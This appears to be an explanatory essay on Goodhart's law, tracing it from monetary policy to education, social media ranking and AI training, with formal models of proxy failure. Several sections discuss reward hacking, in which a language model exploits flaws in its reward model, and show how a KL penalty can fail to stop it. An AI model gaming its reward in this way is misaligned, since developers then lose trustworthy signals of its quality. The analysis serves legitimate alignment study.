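# Can Goodhart-type regularities guide machine learning, social media ranking and education without a unifying formal theory?

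## The regularity and the mechanisms behind it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a reliable guide once people try to raise it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England and noticed the effect in monetary policy in the 1970s. Writers on public spending, hospitals, schools and artificial intelligence have since applied it to their own fields, mostly as a proverb and occasionally as a theorem.

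A *goal* is what someone wants to bring about, and a *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly someone selects or rewards people, policies or machines for scoring high on the proxy. A *Goodhart-type regularity* is the claim that optimisation pressure on a proxy tends to weaken the proxy's link with the goal.

In machine learning, developers want a helpful model, and they train it to score highly on a reward model, a second system that estimates how much human raters would like an answer. Social media companies say they want to benefit their users, and they rank posts by the clicks and viewing time they expect each to get. School authorities want pupils to learn, and they reward or sanction schools by their test scores.

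El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, mention machine learning, social media ranking and education in their opening pages as fields where the same law matters. Many others make this connection, and people regularly apply warnings and remedies from one field to another. Yet there is no unifying formal theory, meaning one set of definitions and theorems from which the behaviour in all three would follow. Does a rough regularity help in all three anyway, or do the fields share little more than a phrase?

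### From a remark about money to a proverb

In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. They could not control inflation directly, so each bank tried to control a measure of the money supply that had so far moved in step with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some of this was to be expected after the oil shock and property bust of 1973–74, but Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets (*Goodhart's law*, 2018, reposted by a central-banking blog). At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

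In the same account, Goodhart describes his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation, with no deeper analysis. He said in an interview for Radix UK's *Big data* that it had done more for his name than perhaps hundreds of serious articles.

Goodhart's sentence is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it concerns a statistical regularity, meaning a relationship between two quantities in past data. Some printings also hedge the claim with "tend to", while others omit those words. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* has "start to collapse", and socialscience.international's *Charles Goodhart* has "will collapse", which it attributes to his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*.

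Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a similar idea in the same decade, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think he arguably did so before Goodhart. Campbell's law, as they quote it, is that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in social decisions, the more it is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the social process it was meant to track. The first of these claims would hold if a crime statistic became worthless while the police went on working exactly as before, but Campbell adds that the policing gets worse as well. He also describes corruption that increases with use, whereas Goodhart's regularity either holds or collapses.

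The version most people know developed in two steps. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated "Goodhart's Law" as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities, wrote that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording leaves out the hedge and the statistical regularity in Goodhart's original, so it no longer mentions what the measure was supposed to be related to.

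In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the writer Dan Davies objects to this substitution, arguing that Goodhart did not oppose targets in general and, as a central banker, could hardly have done so. Any organisation too large for one manager to keep track of needs numbers that trigger action when they drift too far from normal, and a number used that way is a target. Davies then offers counterexamples to the proverb. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. Anyone trying to eliminate smallpox can target the number of infections and still use that number to judge progress. Central banks have mostly dropped intermediate targets and now target inflation directly, which has its own problems but not the one Goodhart saw. On this reading, the law is about proxies for the hidden state of a complicated system,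 and its lesson is to target what you care about rather than something you believe is related to it. Davies also thinks people misunderstand "teaching to the test", and that the fault lies with whoever failed to test for the outcome they wanted.

The counterexamples show that the proverb is not universally true, because some measures do not go bad when they become targets. The advice that Davies draws from this is harder to follow. It works for room temperature because a thermometer reading is very nearly the goal itself. For learning, benefit to users and helpfulness, every available number is a stand-in, and even a better test is only a stand-in for learning. Nor does closeness to the goal give complete protection. Public spending is about as easy to count as anything in government, yet Hood and Piotrowska found plenty of what they call creative categorisation in their interviews and case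 studies from the United Kingdom. If ministers have promised to protect one type of spending, officials have a reason to file as much as possible under that heading, and the reported total drifts away from the true one. Davies grants the general point. He regards gaming as a wider and messier problem than the one Goodhart described, and Hood and Piotrowska note that Goodhart's formulation did not include the word "gaming".

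### Stalling, falling and ending up worse

None of these wordings specifies how bad the outcome is, and people who invoke the law often conflate three outcomes. In the *weak form*, under enough pressure, the goal stops improving while the proxy keeps rising. In the *strong form*, the goal falls instead. *Net harm* is the further claim that the goal ends lower than it was before any optimisation.

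In an example with invented numbers for a school system, the test score rises in the same way in each case, and only the amount of learning differs.

| | No pressure | Moderate pressure | Heavy pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (proxy) | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Learning: weak form | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Learning: strong form, no net harm | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Learning: strong form and net harm | 50 | 60 | 40 |

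Each row calls for a different decision. In the weak form, going from moderate to heavy pressure wastes effort but does no damage. In the strong form, an authority applying heavy pressure should ease off, although its pupils are still better off than they would be under no pressure. Under net harm, heavy pressure leaves pupils worse off than no pressure. Even in that bottom row, moderate pressure is at least as good as any other policy, so showing that heavy pressure did net harm is not enough to justify abolishing testing.

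The literature uses "harmful" and "strong" inconsistently. For El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a weak Goodhart's law holds when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and a strong one when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise describes optimisation as "actively harmful" in the regime where the expected goal decreases under further optimisation. Under both definitions, further optimisation can be harmful even if the goal remains above its starting point. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use a much stricter definition, reserving "strong" for cases in which the goal falls to its minimum. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a decline from net harm when discussing a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking. They observe that extreme drilling can be less effective than moderate drilling, but that this does not make the overall result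 worse than no drilling.

### Regressional: selecting on noise

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of AI, proposed that at least four different mechanisms can make a proxy diverge from a goal, and he and David Manheim later worked them out in more detail. They define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their model, a regulator cannot see the goal and so accepts only options whose proxy value is above some threshold.

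The regressional mechanism requires only an imperfect measure. Suppose an employer hires on an interview score, which is the candidate's real ability (the goal) plus an error from factors such as luck on the day or a friendly panel. Ability and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a candidate scores 4, how able is this person likely to be?

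The answer is 2. Ability and error have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, so there is no reason to credit either with more of the 4 than the other, and on average each contributes half. The general rule for independent normal variables is

expected goal = proxy score × (variance of goal) ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error),

which here comes to 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. A score of 2 predicts an ability of 1, and a score of 6 predicts 3.

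So the employer will be disappointed, and more disappointed the higher the score. Expected ability falls short of the score by 1 at a score of 2 and by 3 at a score of 6. The choice is also worse than it would be if the employer could see ability directly. Only about one candidate in 430 scores 4 or more, and a candidate at that cut-off has an expected ability of 2. If the employer selected the ablest one in 430 instead, the cut-off would be an ability of about 2.8. But expected ability keeps rising with the score, so picking a candidate with a 6 is always better than picking one with a 4. By itself, this mechanism produces neither the weak form nor the strong form, and it certainly produces no net harm.

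The correlation between score and ability does weaken among the top scorers. About nine in ten of the candidates who score above 4 score below 5, so their expected abilities lie between 2 and 2.5. Their actual abilities scatter around those values with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the score hardly separates the good from the very good within this group. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a "very weak" Goodhart's law for normal errors, because the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly as the employer becomes more selective. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the situation "benign", because the goal keeps growing regardless. Whether this counts as a Goodhart effect depends partly on the definition. It does under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, and they consider it the most fundamental Goodhart effect, because an inexact measure always diverges from the goal in the tail.

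The example depends on its assumptions. If extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, or if the error depends on the goal, the expected value of the goal can level off or fall. There are theorems on when this happens.

The remedy is to discount the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat: "just use Bayes", which means combining the score with prior knowledge of how ability and error vary. Discounting can change which candidate the employer chooses, as well as how much ability the employer expects. Suppose a rival candidate scored only 3.5, but on a more careful assessment with an error variance of 0.25. The rule multiplies that score by 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, and predicts an ability of 2.8, so the rival is the better hire. The employer can also pay for a more accurate interview. The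 employer should not avoid high scorers, since the top scorer is still the best choice among candidates who sat the same interview. All of this assumes that the employer knows roughly how large the errors are, which takes some record of how earlier hires turned out.

### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

A proxy may track the goal very well over the range in which anyone has looked and badly outside it. The extremal mechanism consists in selection pushing matters outside. Take a goal that depends on the proxy as follows:

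goal = proxy − proxy² ÷ 10.

A goal and its proxy can be almost equal while the proxy is between 0 and 1, then diverge as the proxy is pushed higher. On one noiseless curve, the goal is 0.9 at a proxy value of 1, and a straight line fits well up to that point. The goal then peaks at 2.5 when the proxy reaches 5, returns to its starting value of 0 at 10, and falls to −2.4 at 12, so pushing the proxy beyond 10 does net harm. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of case model insufficiency, because the person fitting the line left out a term that was too small to notice in the observed range. They mention machine-learning systems that fit too simple a formula to limited data as a common example.

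They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship changes past some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it can bear. Someone who has correctly learned how measured wind speed relates to storm damage on ordinary days will then misjudge the damage in stronger winds, and fitting a better curve to the data from ordinary days would not have helped.

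*Embedded Agency* calls this mechanism "especially scary" because it gives so little warning. The proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimisation, then change sharply once optimisation is strong enough to push the system into new states. Even a careful trial under weak optimisation therefore gives little evidence of what will happen under strong optimisation.

Here one can keep the proxy within the range where someone has checked it against the goal, raise the pressure in steps, measure the goal separately at each step, and stop when the goal stops improving. The advice to the employer, to take the top scorer and discount the score, doesn't work in this case. On the curve above, the top scorer is the worst option available, and a proportional discount can't fix that because higher scores now go with worse results on the goal.

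### Causal: pushing on the wrong thing

So far the optimiser has only picked among existing options. Very often people instead intervene to raise the proxy. Whether this also advances the goal depends on how the two are causally related, which a correlation in old data does not establish.

In a school example from Manheim and Garrabrant, two tests correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, scores rise, but the skill no longer varies much between pupils, so the two tests probably correlate less than before. If the teacher alters the grades instead, the grades change but learning does not improve, however strong the pressure to raise them.

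In their windmill example, a planner starts with an accurate model of wind speeds, uses it to choose a site, and builds many windmills there. The windmills slow the wind, so the model is no longer accurate. If the planner had only picked the windiest spot and built nothing, the model would have stayed accurate.

A planner or school in this position has to find out how the proxy responds to the specific action they are considering. They could run a trial, taking the action in some places but not others and comparing the goal using a measure that the action does not affect. They could also act on a known cause of the goal and let the proxy change as a result, e.g. by teaching the subject rather than the test. Discounting the score by a fixed fraction would not help the school with altered grades, because there is no true gain in the score to recover. Applying less pressure would not help much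 either, because a teacher who alters fewer grades spoils less information but still does not improve students' learning.

### Adversarial: other people respond

The last mechanism requires someone else with their own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases, depending on whether the regulator rewards people for doing well on the measure.

Even without payment, an agent who knows which measure the regulator will select on can exploit it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the regulator's measure is the regulator's goal plus some irrelevant feature. The agent arranges things so that options high in this feature also serve the agent. The feature doesn't predict whether an option serves the agent across all options, but it does among those the regulator selects, because a high measure often means a lot of the feature. The regulator's selection therefore tends to benefit the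 agent. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the case closest to Campbell's law.

Payment introduces what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, after the story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to claim it. In the story, India ended up with more cobras than before, so the reward would have done net harm. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed", and much of the folklore around Goodhart's law is similarly uncertain. Hood and Piotrowska retell a Soviet cartoon from the 1950s, "famous if perhaps apocryphal", about a factory that met its annual target for nails, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. They like it as an illustration because nobody in it lies or breaks a rule, yet the planners don't get what they wanted. Their own evidence on spending categories in the United Kingdom is much better documented.

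People who respond to a measure can also respond to attempts to fix it, so the remedies differ in kind from the ones above. *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, on performance ratings in the English health service, recommends unpredictability through unannounced inspections, which Jeremy Bentham advocated nearly 200 years earlier, and some uncertainty in the targets themselves. It compares this to unseen examinations, in which students who cannot know which questions will come up are safest if they cover the whole syllabus, as the examiner wanted. Unpredictability does not reduce noise. An interview score does not become more accurate because the candidate could not foresee the questions, and unpredictability cannot improve a wind gauge's readings because the wind does not respond to being measured.

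### One name for four problems

These pieces of advice can contradict each other. If noise is the only problem, one should still choose the option with the highest score but expect its true value to be lower. But choosing the highest score is itself the mistake when the proxy has left its familiar range. Similarly, publishing the full formula lets outsiders find a missing term, but it also shows everyone with something to gain what to aim at.

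Goodhart's own case suggests that practitioners will find it difficult to tell which mechanism they are facing. Each central bank picked the monetary measure with the steadiest past relationship to income. Some of that steadiness was presumably luck, so the relationship would on average be less steady afterwards. That would be the regressional mechanism, and the remedy would have been to expect less steadiness. Goodhart himself points to behaviour. He thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change what they do when policy changes, so that relationships from the old regime mislead in the new one. On that explanation, lower expectations would not have saved the targets. He adds, in *Goodhart's law*, that authorities who have set a target often want to be seen meeting it, and may ignore others manipulating the figures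 or change their own conduct so as to claim a success. That would call for an outside inspector. The oil shock, which was going on the whole time, might also have broken some of these relationships without any targets.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms often occur together, and they suspect that people have stretched the term "Goodhart's Law", perhaps to the point of ambiguity. The name is still of some use because it prompts people to ask whether the goal is still moving with the proxy, which many of them would not otherwise have asked. But a practitioner who hears only that a proxy is "subject to Goodhart's law" still doesn't know whether to discount it, optimize it less hard, run a trial or send in an inspector. The name alone may be of little help to that practitioner if it is all the four mechanisms have in common.

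## What the formal models prove

Several researchers have proved theorems about when a proxy diverges from its goal. They assume a simplified world where the goal is a known mathematical function, so they can calculate how it changes as someone maximises the proxy. Nobody has such a function for learning or for benefit to users, but a theorem can still give someone who runs a school or trains a language model a set of conditions to compare with their own situation.

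### Leaving things out of the proxy

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can mention only some of them to a powerful machine. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lower bound. The machine then increases a proxy that depends only on the attributes the person mentioned.

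If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is by contradiction. If one of these attributes were still above its bound, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

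Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a content recommendation platform whose goal is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They represent limited attention by requiring the squares of these four numbers to add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each attribute. Suppose the platform can measure only revenue and engagement quality, it maximises their sum, and no attribute can go below zero. It then ends up with about 7.1 on each of these and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the goal's value rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

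An attribute at its lower bound is not always a loss, though. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Sven Neth, describes a case where two features x and y can add up to at most 5, the goal is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximising y drives x to its lower bound, but it also maximises the goal, because each unit of y uses as much of the shared limit as a unit of x and adds twice as much to the goal.

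Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition, compactness, to show harm. It requires that, for any chosen level of the goal, the set of states that the resources allow and that are at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result either exceeds the available resources or is bad. Suitably strong diminishing returns on every attribute guarantee compactness. If compactness holds and an attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes the goal below any given level. This holds for every proxy that omits something and for every route the machine might take.

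The model assumes that every gain in any attribute uses up resources, so once these run out, more of one attribute always means less of another. This excludes cases where one gain helps produce another. For example, a pupil who learns to read better may well find history easier too.

### A world with two good things

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, and a small example shows why. Suppose we care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the goal is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Feasible states satisfy

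2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with x and y at least 0.

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising x alone puts y at 0, where the constraint allows 2ˣ to reach 19, so x and the goal are both about 4.25.

Whether this is a disaster depends on the starting point. Suppose the optimiser raises x and leaves y unchanged until x cannot rise further without changing y.

| Start (x, y) | Goal at the start | Highest value on the way | Goal at the end |
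|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, at (4, 2) | 4.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

From (3, 3), the goal rises a little and then falls well below its starting value, which is the strong form with net harm. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to 4.25, which is the strong form without net harm. From (0, 0), there is no beauty to lose, so the goal rises with the proxy throughout. It never reaches 6.64, but neither the weak nor the strong form occurs.

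The goal starts to fall because further gains in happiness (x) require giving up beauty (y). At (4, 2) the resources have run out, and a small further gain in x reduces y by about four times as much. That ratio keeps rising as x increases. A less efficient optimiser might sacrifice beauty before it had to, and the goal would then fall sooner, but the end point would be the same.

This world satisfies compactness, yet starting from (2, 2), the optimiser leaves us slightly better off because beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the goal's value would end at about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, which they may not be in a given case. Neth argues that compactness is too weak in this respect, because it can hold even when maximising the proxy does no net harm.

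The compactness condition is also too strong, because no goal that is bounded below can satisfy it. Surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we squash x + y in the same example onto a scale from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, the ranking of states stays the same, and from (3, 3) the goal still ends below its starting value. But compactness now fails, because every state scores above 0.

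One of Neth's two replacements, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every state where the goal is at its best, some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then can't give the best result, because it drives all the unmentioned features to their lower bounds. The example meets this condition, since its best state has plenty of beauty. The condition and its conclusion are both modest, and the path from (0, 0) shows that the condition doesn't even imply the weak form.

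*Actual Balance* holds when some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound today and every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than today. This condition implies net harm in the long run. It holds if today's state is (3, 3), since no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if today's state is (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

Actual Balance is much easier to think about than compactness because it needs only a ranking of outcomes. A head teacher can ask whether a school with the highest possible test scores, and everything untested at its worst possible level, would be worse than their current school. It presumably would be. Next year's exam targets won't necessarily do harm, though, because the theorem is about the eventual result of maximisation, and Neth proves nothing about how quickly that result is reached.

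Neth also suggests weighing the loss from using a proxy against the resources needed to do without one. In the example, maximising x instead of the goal loses 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. If finding out what the goal is and maximising it directly would take resources worth more than that, it is better to keep maximising x. An optimiser who starts at (2, 2) and stops at (4, 2) loses only about 0.64, so stopping at the right moment avoids most of the loss.

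Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy during optimization. At (4, 2), a little more beauty takes only a quarter of the resources that a little more happiness does and is worth the same, so switching the proxy to y would make the goal rise again. They prove that such changes can lead to the best feasible state if the proxy always consists of the attributes that currently give the most and the least value for the resources they use, and the machine holds everything else fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and how much it matters, and we only wanted a proxy because we couldn't do that. Neth instead suggests "chill optimization", which means stopping as soon as things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to tell, because the damage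 may show up late or something else may have caused it.

### Mentioning everything, with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can fail even when it includes everything people care about. In one of their models, the proxy increases with every attribute that people value but trades the attributes off at different rates than people do. The machine then ends up somewhere on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that for every point on the frontier, including the worst one, some proxy of this kind leads there.

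In Neth's world, the proxy 20x + y counts both happiness and beauty, yet maximising it leads to the same corner as maximising x alone. At that corner, gaining a little beauty means giving up about a nineteenth as much happiness. The proxy values beauty at only a twentieth of happiness, so this trade would lower its value. The weights have to be badly wrong for this to happen. Someone who maximised 2x + y, with the weights wrong by a factor of two, would end up near (3.74, 2.74), with a total of 6.47, less than 3 per cent below the best possible result.

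Two further models in the same paper concern proxies that agree with the goal almost everywhere. In one, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It agrees with its designers about three settings but gives its highest rating to the fourth, in which two trains collide. An optimiser seeking the highest-rated setting will therefore choose the collision. Adding switches greatly increases the number of settings, but one wrong rating can still lead to a collision. In a continuous version, Cross and colleagues take the goal and add a thin spike at its worst point. They prove that such a proxy exists however closely the designers require the two functions to match, short of perfectly.

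They acknowledge that this proves only that such a proxy can exist. The spike is not a natural shape for a proxy, and estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. They suggest optimising less strongly, for example with a quantiliser, a system that picks at random from the top fraction of options. If the collision is one option in a million and the quantiliser picks from the top 1 per cent, it will choose the collision about once in ten thousand tries, whereas a maximiser will choose it every time.

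*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to tell a machine about the goal. The baseline is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the goal or the environment. Such a policy is usually useless but harmless. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there. A very capable robot that maximises an arbitrary objective is far more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit that objective.

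They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable machine that maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes does worse than the harmless baseline, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Under the same conditions, a machine with suitably limited capabilities does better than the baseline. Heavy pressure therefore produces net harm and moderate pressure produces a gain, as in Neth's path from (3, 3), but this result follows from assumptions about information rather than resources.

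### When the proxy is noisy

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that the proxy is the goal plus a random error, as in the earlier example of an employer who hires on interview scores. In that example, ability and error both followed bell curves, and a candidate who scored 6 was always a better bet than one who scored 4. Whether a higher score is always a better bet depends on how often very large errors occur.

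Suppose 99 interviews in 100 work as before, but the other is botched and its error is typically ten times as large. A candidate who scores 4 probably had a normal interview, and their expected ability is about 1.87, slightly below the 2 of the original example. Expected ability falls to about 1.53 at a score of 5, 0.34 at 6, and less than 0.1 at 8. Scoring 6 in a normal interview takes a very rare combination of talent and luck, so a botched interview is more likely. Of these four candidates, the employer should now hire the one who scored 4.

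A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. The errors in the botched interviews look heavy-tailed only over a limited range, because they follow a wide bell curve. Kwa and colleagues assume that the error is independent of the goal, that it is slightly more than heavy-tailed, and that extreme values of the goal are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. They prove that as the cut-off rises, the expected goal among the selected options returns to the average over all options. If the error is still independent but has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal instead grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy.

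The "catastrophe" in Kwa and colleagues' title is therefore milder than it sounds. Extreme selection does no better than picking at random, so it loses any gain from moderate selection. That loss can be an example of the strong form, but it isn't net harm.

They mainly study a safeguard. When developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, they usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original can't behave much worse than it.

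This hope can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and a new model does so with probability 1/t but otherwise behaves as before. This adds more than 1 to the average reward, while the divergence between the models is about 0.013 at t = 1,000 and about 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000. Raising t therefore keeps the gain in reward but reduces the penalty to almost nothing. If the high rewards are all error, the new model is no more helpful than the original. If rewards followed a standard bell curve, the same change at t = 1,000 would produce a divergence of about 500.

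Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist and say that whether training produces one depends on how the training proceeds. Capping rewards would rule them out, but a capped reward can fail to match the goal. For example, it would give a stock-trading program no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

Kwa and colleagues also sampled scores from two open reward models. Two of the three samples looked roughly like a bell curve and the third was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors have light tails. If the errors were also independent of the goal, quality should keep improving, but in earlier experiments with reward models it eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, though they say a better search might find heavy tails.

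### When the error depends on the goal

Assuming that rating errors are independent of quality is natural when the errors come from luck on the day, but it is a poor assumption when a proposal persuades its judges by misleading them, because the high rating and the low quality then have the same cause.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample that shows how fragile the reassuring theorem is. In the interview example, suppose that ability follows a standard bell curve and that the error has a variance of 4 for everyone. Expected ability is then a fifth of the score and rises without limit. Now suppose that the interviewers learn to assess everyone perfectly except candidates with ability between −1 and 1, for whom the errors stay the same. Although the assessments are now more accurate, a candidate with an extremely high score is almost certainly a middling one who got lucky, and expected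 ability approaches 1 as the score rises. (Kwa and colleagues state that it approaches 0, but the limit is 1 because the ablest of the middling candidates needed the least luck. In either case, expected ability stops growing.) The weak form therefore occurs even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of ability.

Majka and El-Mhamdi do not assume independence. They define a weak case in addition to the benign case, where the goal keeps rising, and the strong case, where it falls to its minimum. In the weak case, the expected goal stays below some level lower than its maximum as the cut-off on the proxy rises.

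If the goal and the error jointly follow bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence makes little difference. For a high cut-off m, the expected goal is approximately

m × (variance of goal + covariance) ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error + 2 × covariance),

where the covariance is positive if large errors tend to go with high values of the goal. With a goal variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, the expected goal is 0.8m when there is no dependence. It is about 0.71m if the covariance is 1, and m if the covariance is −1. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the proxy and goal are positively related to begin with. With bell curves that relationship is a straight line, so it can't bend downwards later, and the outcome is always benign.

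The outcome is much worse in their other example, where the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors go with low values of the goal. In one version, the expected goal among options above a cut-off m is about 1/m², so it falls to about 0.01 at a cut-off of 10. This is net harm, and it counts as strong even by Majka and El-Mhamdi's strict definition. If the error has a thinner tail, the expected goal can be about 1/m³ instead, or 0.001 at the same cut-off. A thinner tail would help if the error and the goal were independent, but here it means that a huge error is possible only when the goal is very close to zero.

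Majka and El-Mhamdi presented this one constructed example as a workshop poster in 2025, and they leave open what happens when the goal itself has a heavy tail. But one example is enough to show that diagnosing a proxy requires knowing which options the large errors belong to, not just the tail of its errors.

### Effort that follows the measure

The candidates in these models only sit the interview, and the machines have no objective other than the proxy. Economists had earlier studied people who have their own reasons to respond to a measure. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that agents with several tasks move effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure.

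An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A repair worker spends 32 hours a week at work, half on getting through repairs and half on doing them carefully. Her value to her employer is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, which is 4 + 4 = 8. The employer can count repairs but can't see care, and introduces a large bonus per repair. She now works 49 hours, about half as many again, but spends them all on quantity, and her value falls to 7. If the employer can't measure care, a flat wage is better than this bonus. The same reasoning lies behind many worries about paying teachers by test scores.

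This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with effort as the limited resource. They present their work as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf. But the worker can decide how hard to work as well as how to divide her time, so a bonus can help by increasing total effort. The employer has to weigh that benefit against the neglect of care.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* is the most explicit recent attempt to connect two of these fields. It treats the relationship between a developer and an AI system as a precise instance of Holmström and Milgrom's problem, with the reward model as an incomplete performance measure. Developers have an advantage over most employers because they can inspect a reward model and calculate how it responds to each aspect of an answer. The paper uses this to derive a "distortion index" that predicts,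 before deployment, which aspects of quality a system will neglect and how badly relative to the others. Nobody can inspect a head teacher's or a pupil's response to an exam in this way, so even if the index works, it would not apply to schools as it stands.

The paper also presents reward hacking, meaning that a system exploits flaws in its reward, as a "structural inevitability" whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the goal. But in Neth's case where the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y, the proxy has fewer dimensions, and maximising it still maximises the goal. Any harm therefore depends on further assumptions. The paper's claim that the problem grows without bound as AI systems gain more tools also depends on assumptions. It assumes that the dimensions of quality multiply with combinations of tools, while evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. If every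 pair of tools needed its own check, going from 10 tools to 20 would raise the number of checks from 45 to 190, so doubling the evaluation effort would not be enough. But if most combinations raise no new issues, the argument is much weaker.

### The assumptions side by side

| Model | How the proxy differs from the goal | What the outcome depends on | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Omits attributes | Compactness, and how far the omitted attributes can fall | Goal below any chosen level |
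| Neth | Omits features | Whether losing an omitted feature is worse than the status quo | Net harm |
| Cross and colleagues, trade-off model | Weighs attributes differently | The worst point on the frontier | That point, for some proxy |
| Marklund and colleagues | Contains too little information about the goal | Capability, and how much the designer specifies | Worse than an uninformed policy |
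| Kwa and colleagues, selection model | Adds independent error | How common extreme errors are | Back to the average |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Adds error that may depend on the goal | How goal and error vary together | Goal at its minimum |
| Holmström and Milgrom | Misses some tasks | How effort responds to pay | Neglect of unmeasured tasks |

All of these models allow an imperfect proxy to be useful under some conditions, so none of them supports the unqualified proverb that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They otherwise have little in common, and don't even share a measure of optimisation pressure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure it by the passage of time, Majka and El-Mhamdi by a cut-off, Marklund and colleagues by the machine's capability, and the repair-worker model by the size of the bonus. There is no way to convert between these measures, so one can't take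 a safe level of pressure from one model and apply it in another.

Some of the models' assumptions are incompatible. In Neth's world the goal is x + y and the proxy is x, so the error is −y, which is part of the goal. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about independent errors can't apply there, and following it would be wrong. With light-tailed independent errors, one should select as hard as possible, but someone who starts at (2, 2) in Neth's world should stop at (4, 2). Cross and colleagues don't try to merge even their own three models, each of which has a different kind of world and a different standard for how well the proxy must match the goal.

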